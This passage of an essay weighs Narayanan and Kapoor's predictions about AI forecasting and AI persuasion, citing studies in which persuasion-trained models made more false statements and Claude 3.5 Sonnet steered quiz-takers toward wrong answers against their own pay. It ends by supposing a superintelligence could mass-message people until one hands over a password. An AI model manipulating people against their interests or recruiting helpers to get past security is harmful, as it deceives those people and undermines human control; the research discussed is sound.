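Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore not failed yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for forecasting, because no AI system has been shown to be clearly better than a team of trained people. The tournaments also include many questions about companies and technology, whereas the prediction concerns geopolitics. But the large human lead that once supported the prediction has disappeared. A tie could mean that both sides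 are close to the limit, or that AI is briefly level with people while overtaking them. The next few seasons should help to show which explanation is right.

Two other facts make the comparison harder to interpret. First, human forecasting is improving too, partly because people forecast better when they use AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made them 24 to 28 percent more accurate. Second, people have been wrong about the limit of forecasting accuracy before. Sotala points out that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants in the same project were about events 100 days away, so ordinary forecasters were far from that limit.

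### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They complain that many tests of AI persuasion leave out this important condition and measure only whether people believe a claim at the end of a conversation, which requires no sacrifice. Other tests require only a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

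The largest trials have this weakness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the most persuasive versions tended to make more false statements. But the participants gave up nothing by changing their minds, and the trial mainly compared models with one another.

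A smaller experiment comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct quiz answers. During the quiz, each participant chatted with a persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding. Some persuaders argued for a wrong answer, against the participant's financial interest. Participants chose that answer about 46 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and about 35 percent when it was a person.

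This is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they were not trained salespeople or negotiators. The participants risked only a small bonus, on questions they were often unsure about, and did not know that the advice was bad. Researchers cannot ethically test whether an AI could persuade people to give away their savings or let a stranger into a laboratory, though human criminals do persuade some people to do such things.

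A message's average effect may also matter less than the number of people an AI can send it to. If a message persuades one person in 10,000, sending it to ten million people persuades about 1,000. A superintelligence seeking help might need only one of those 1,000 people to have the right password.
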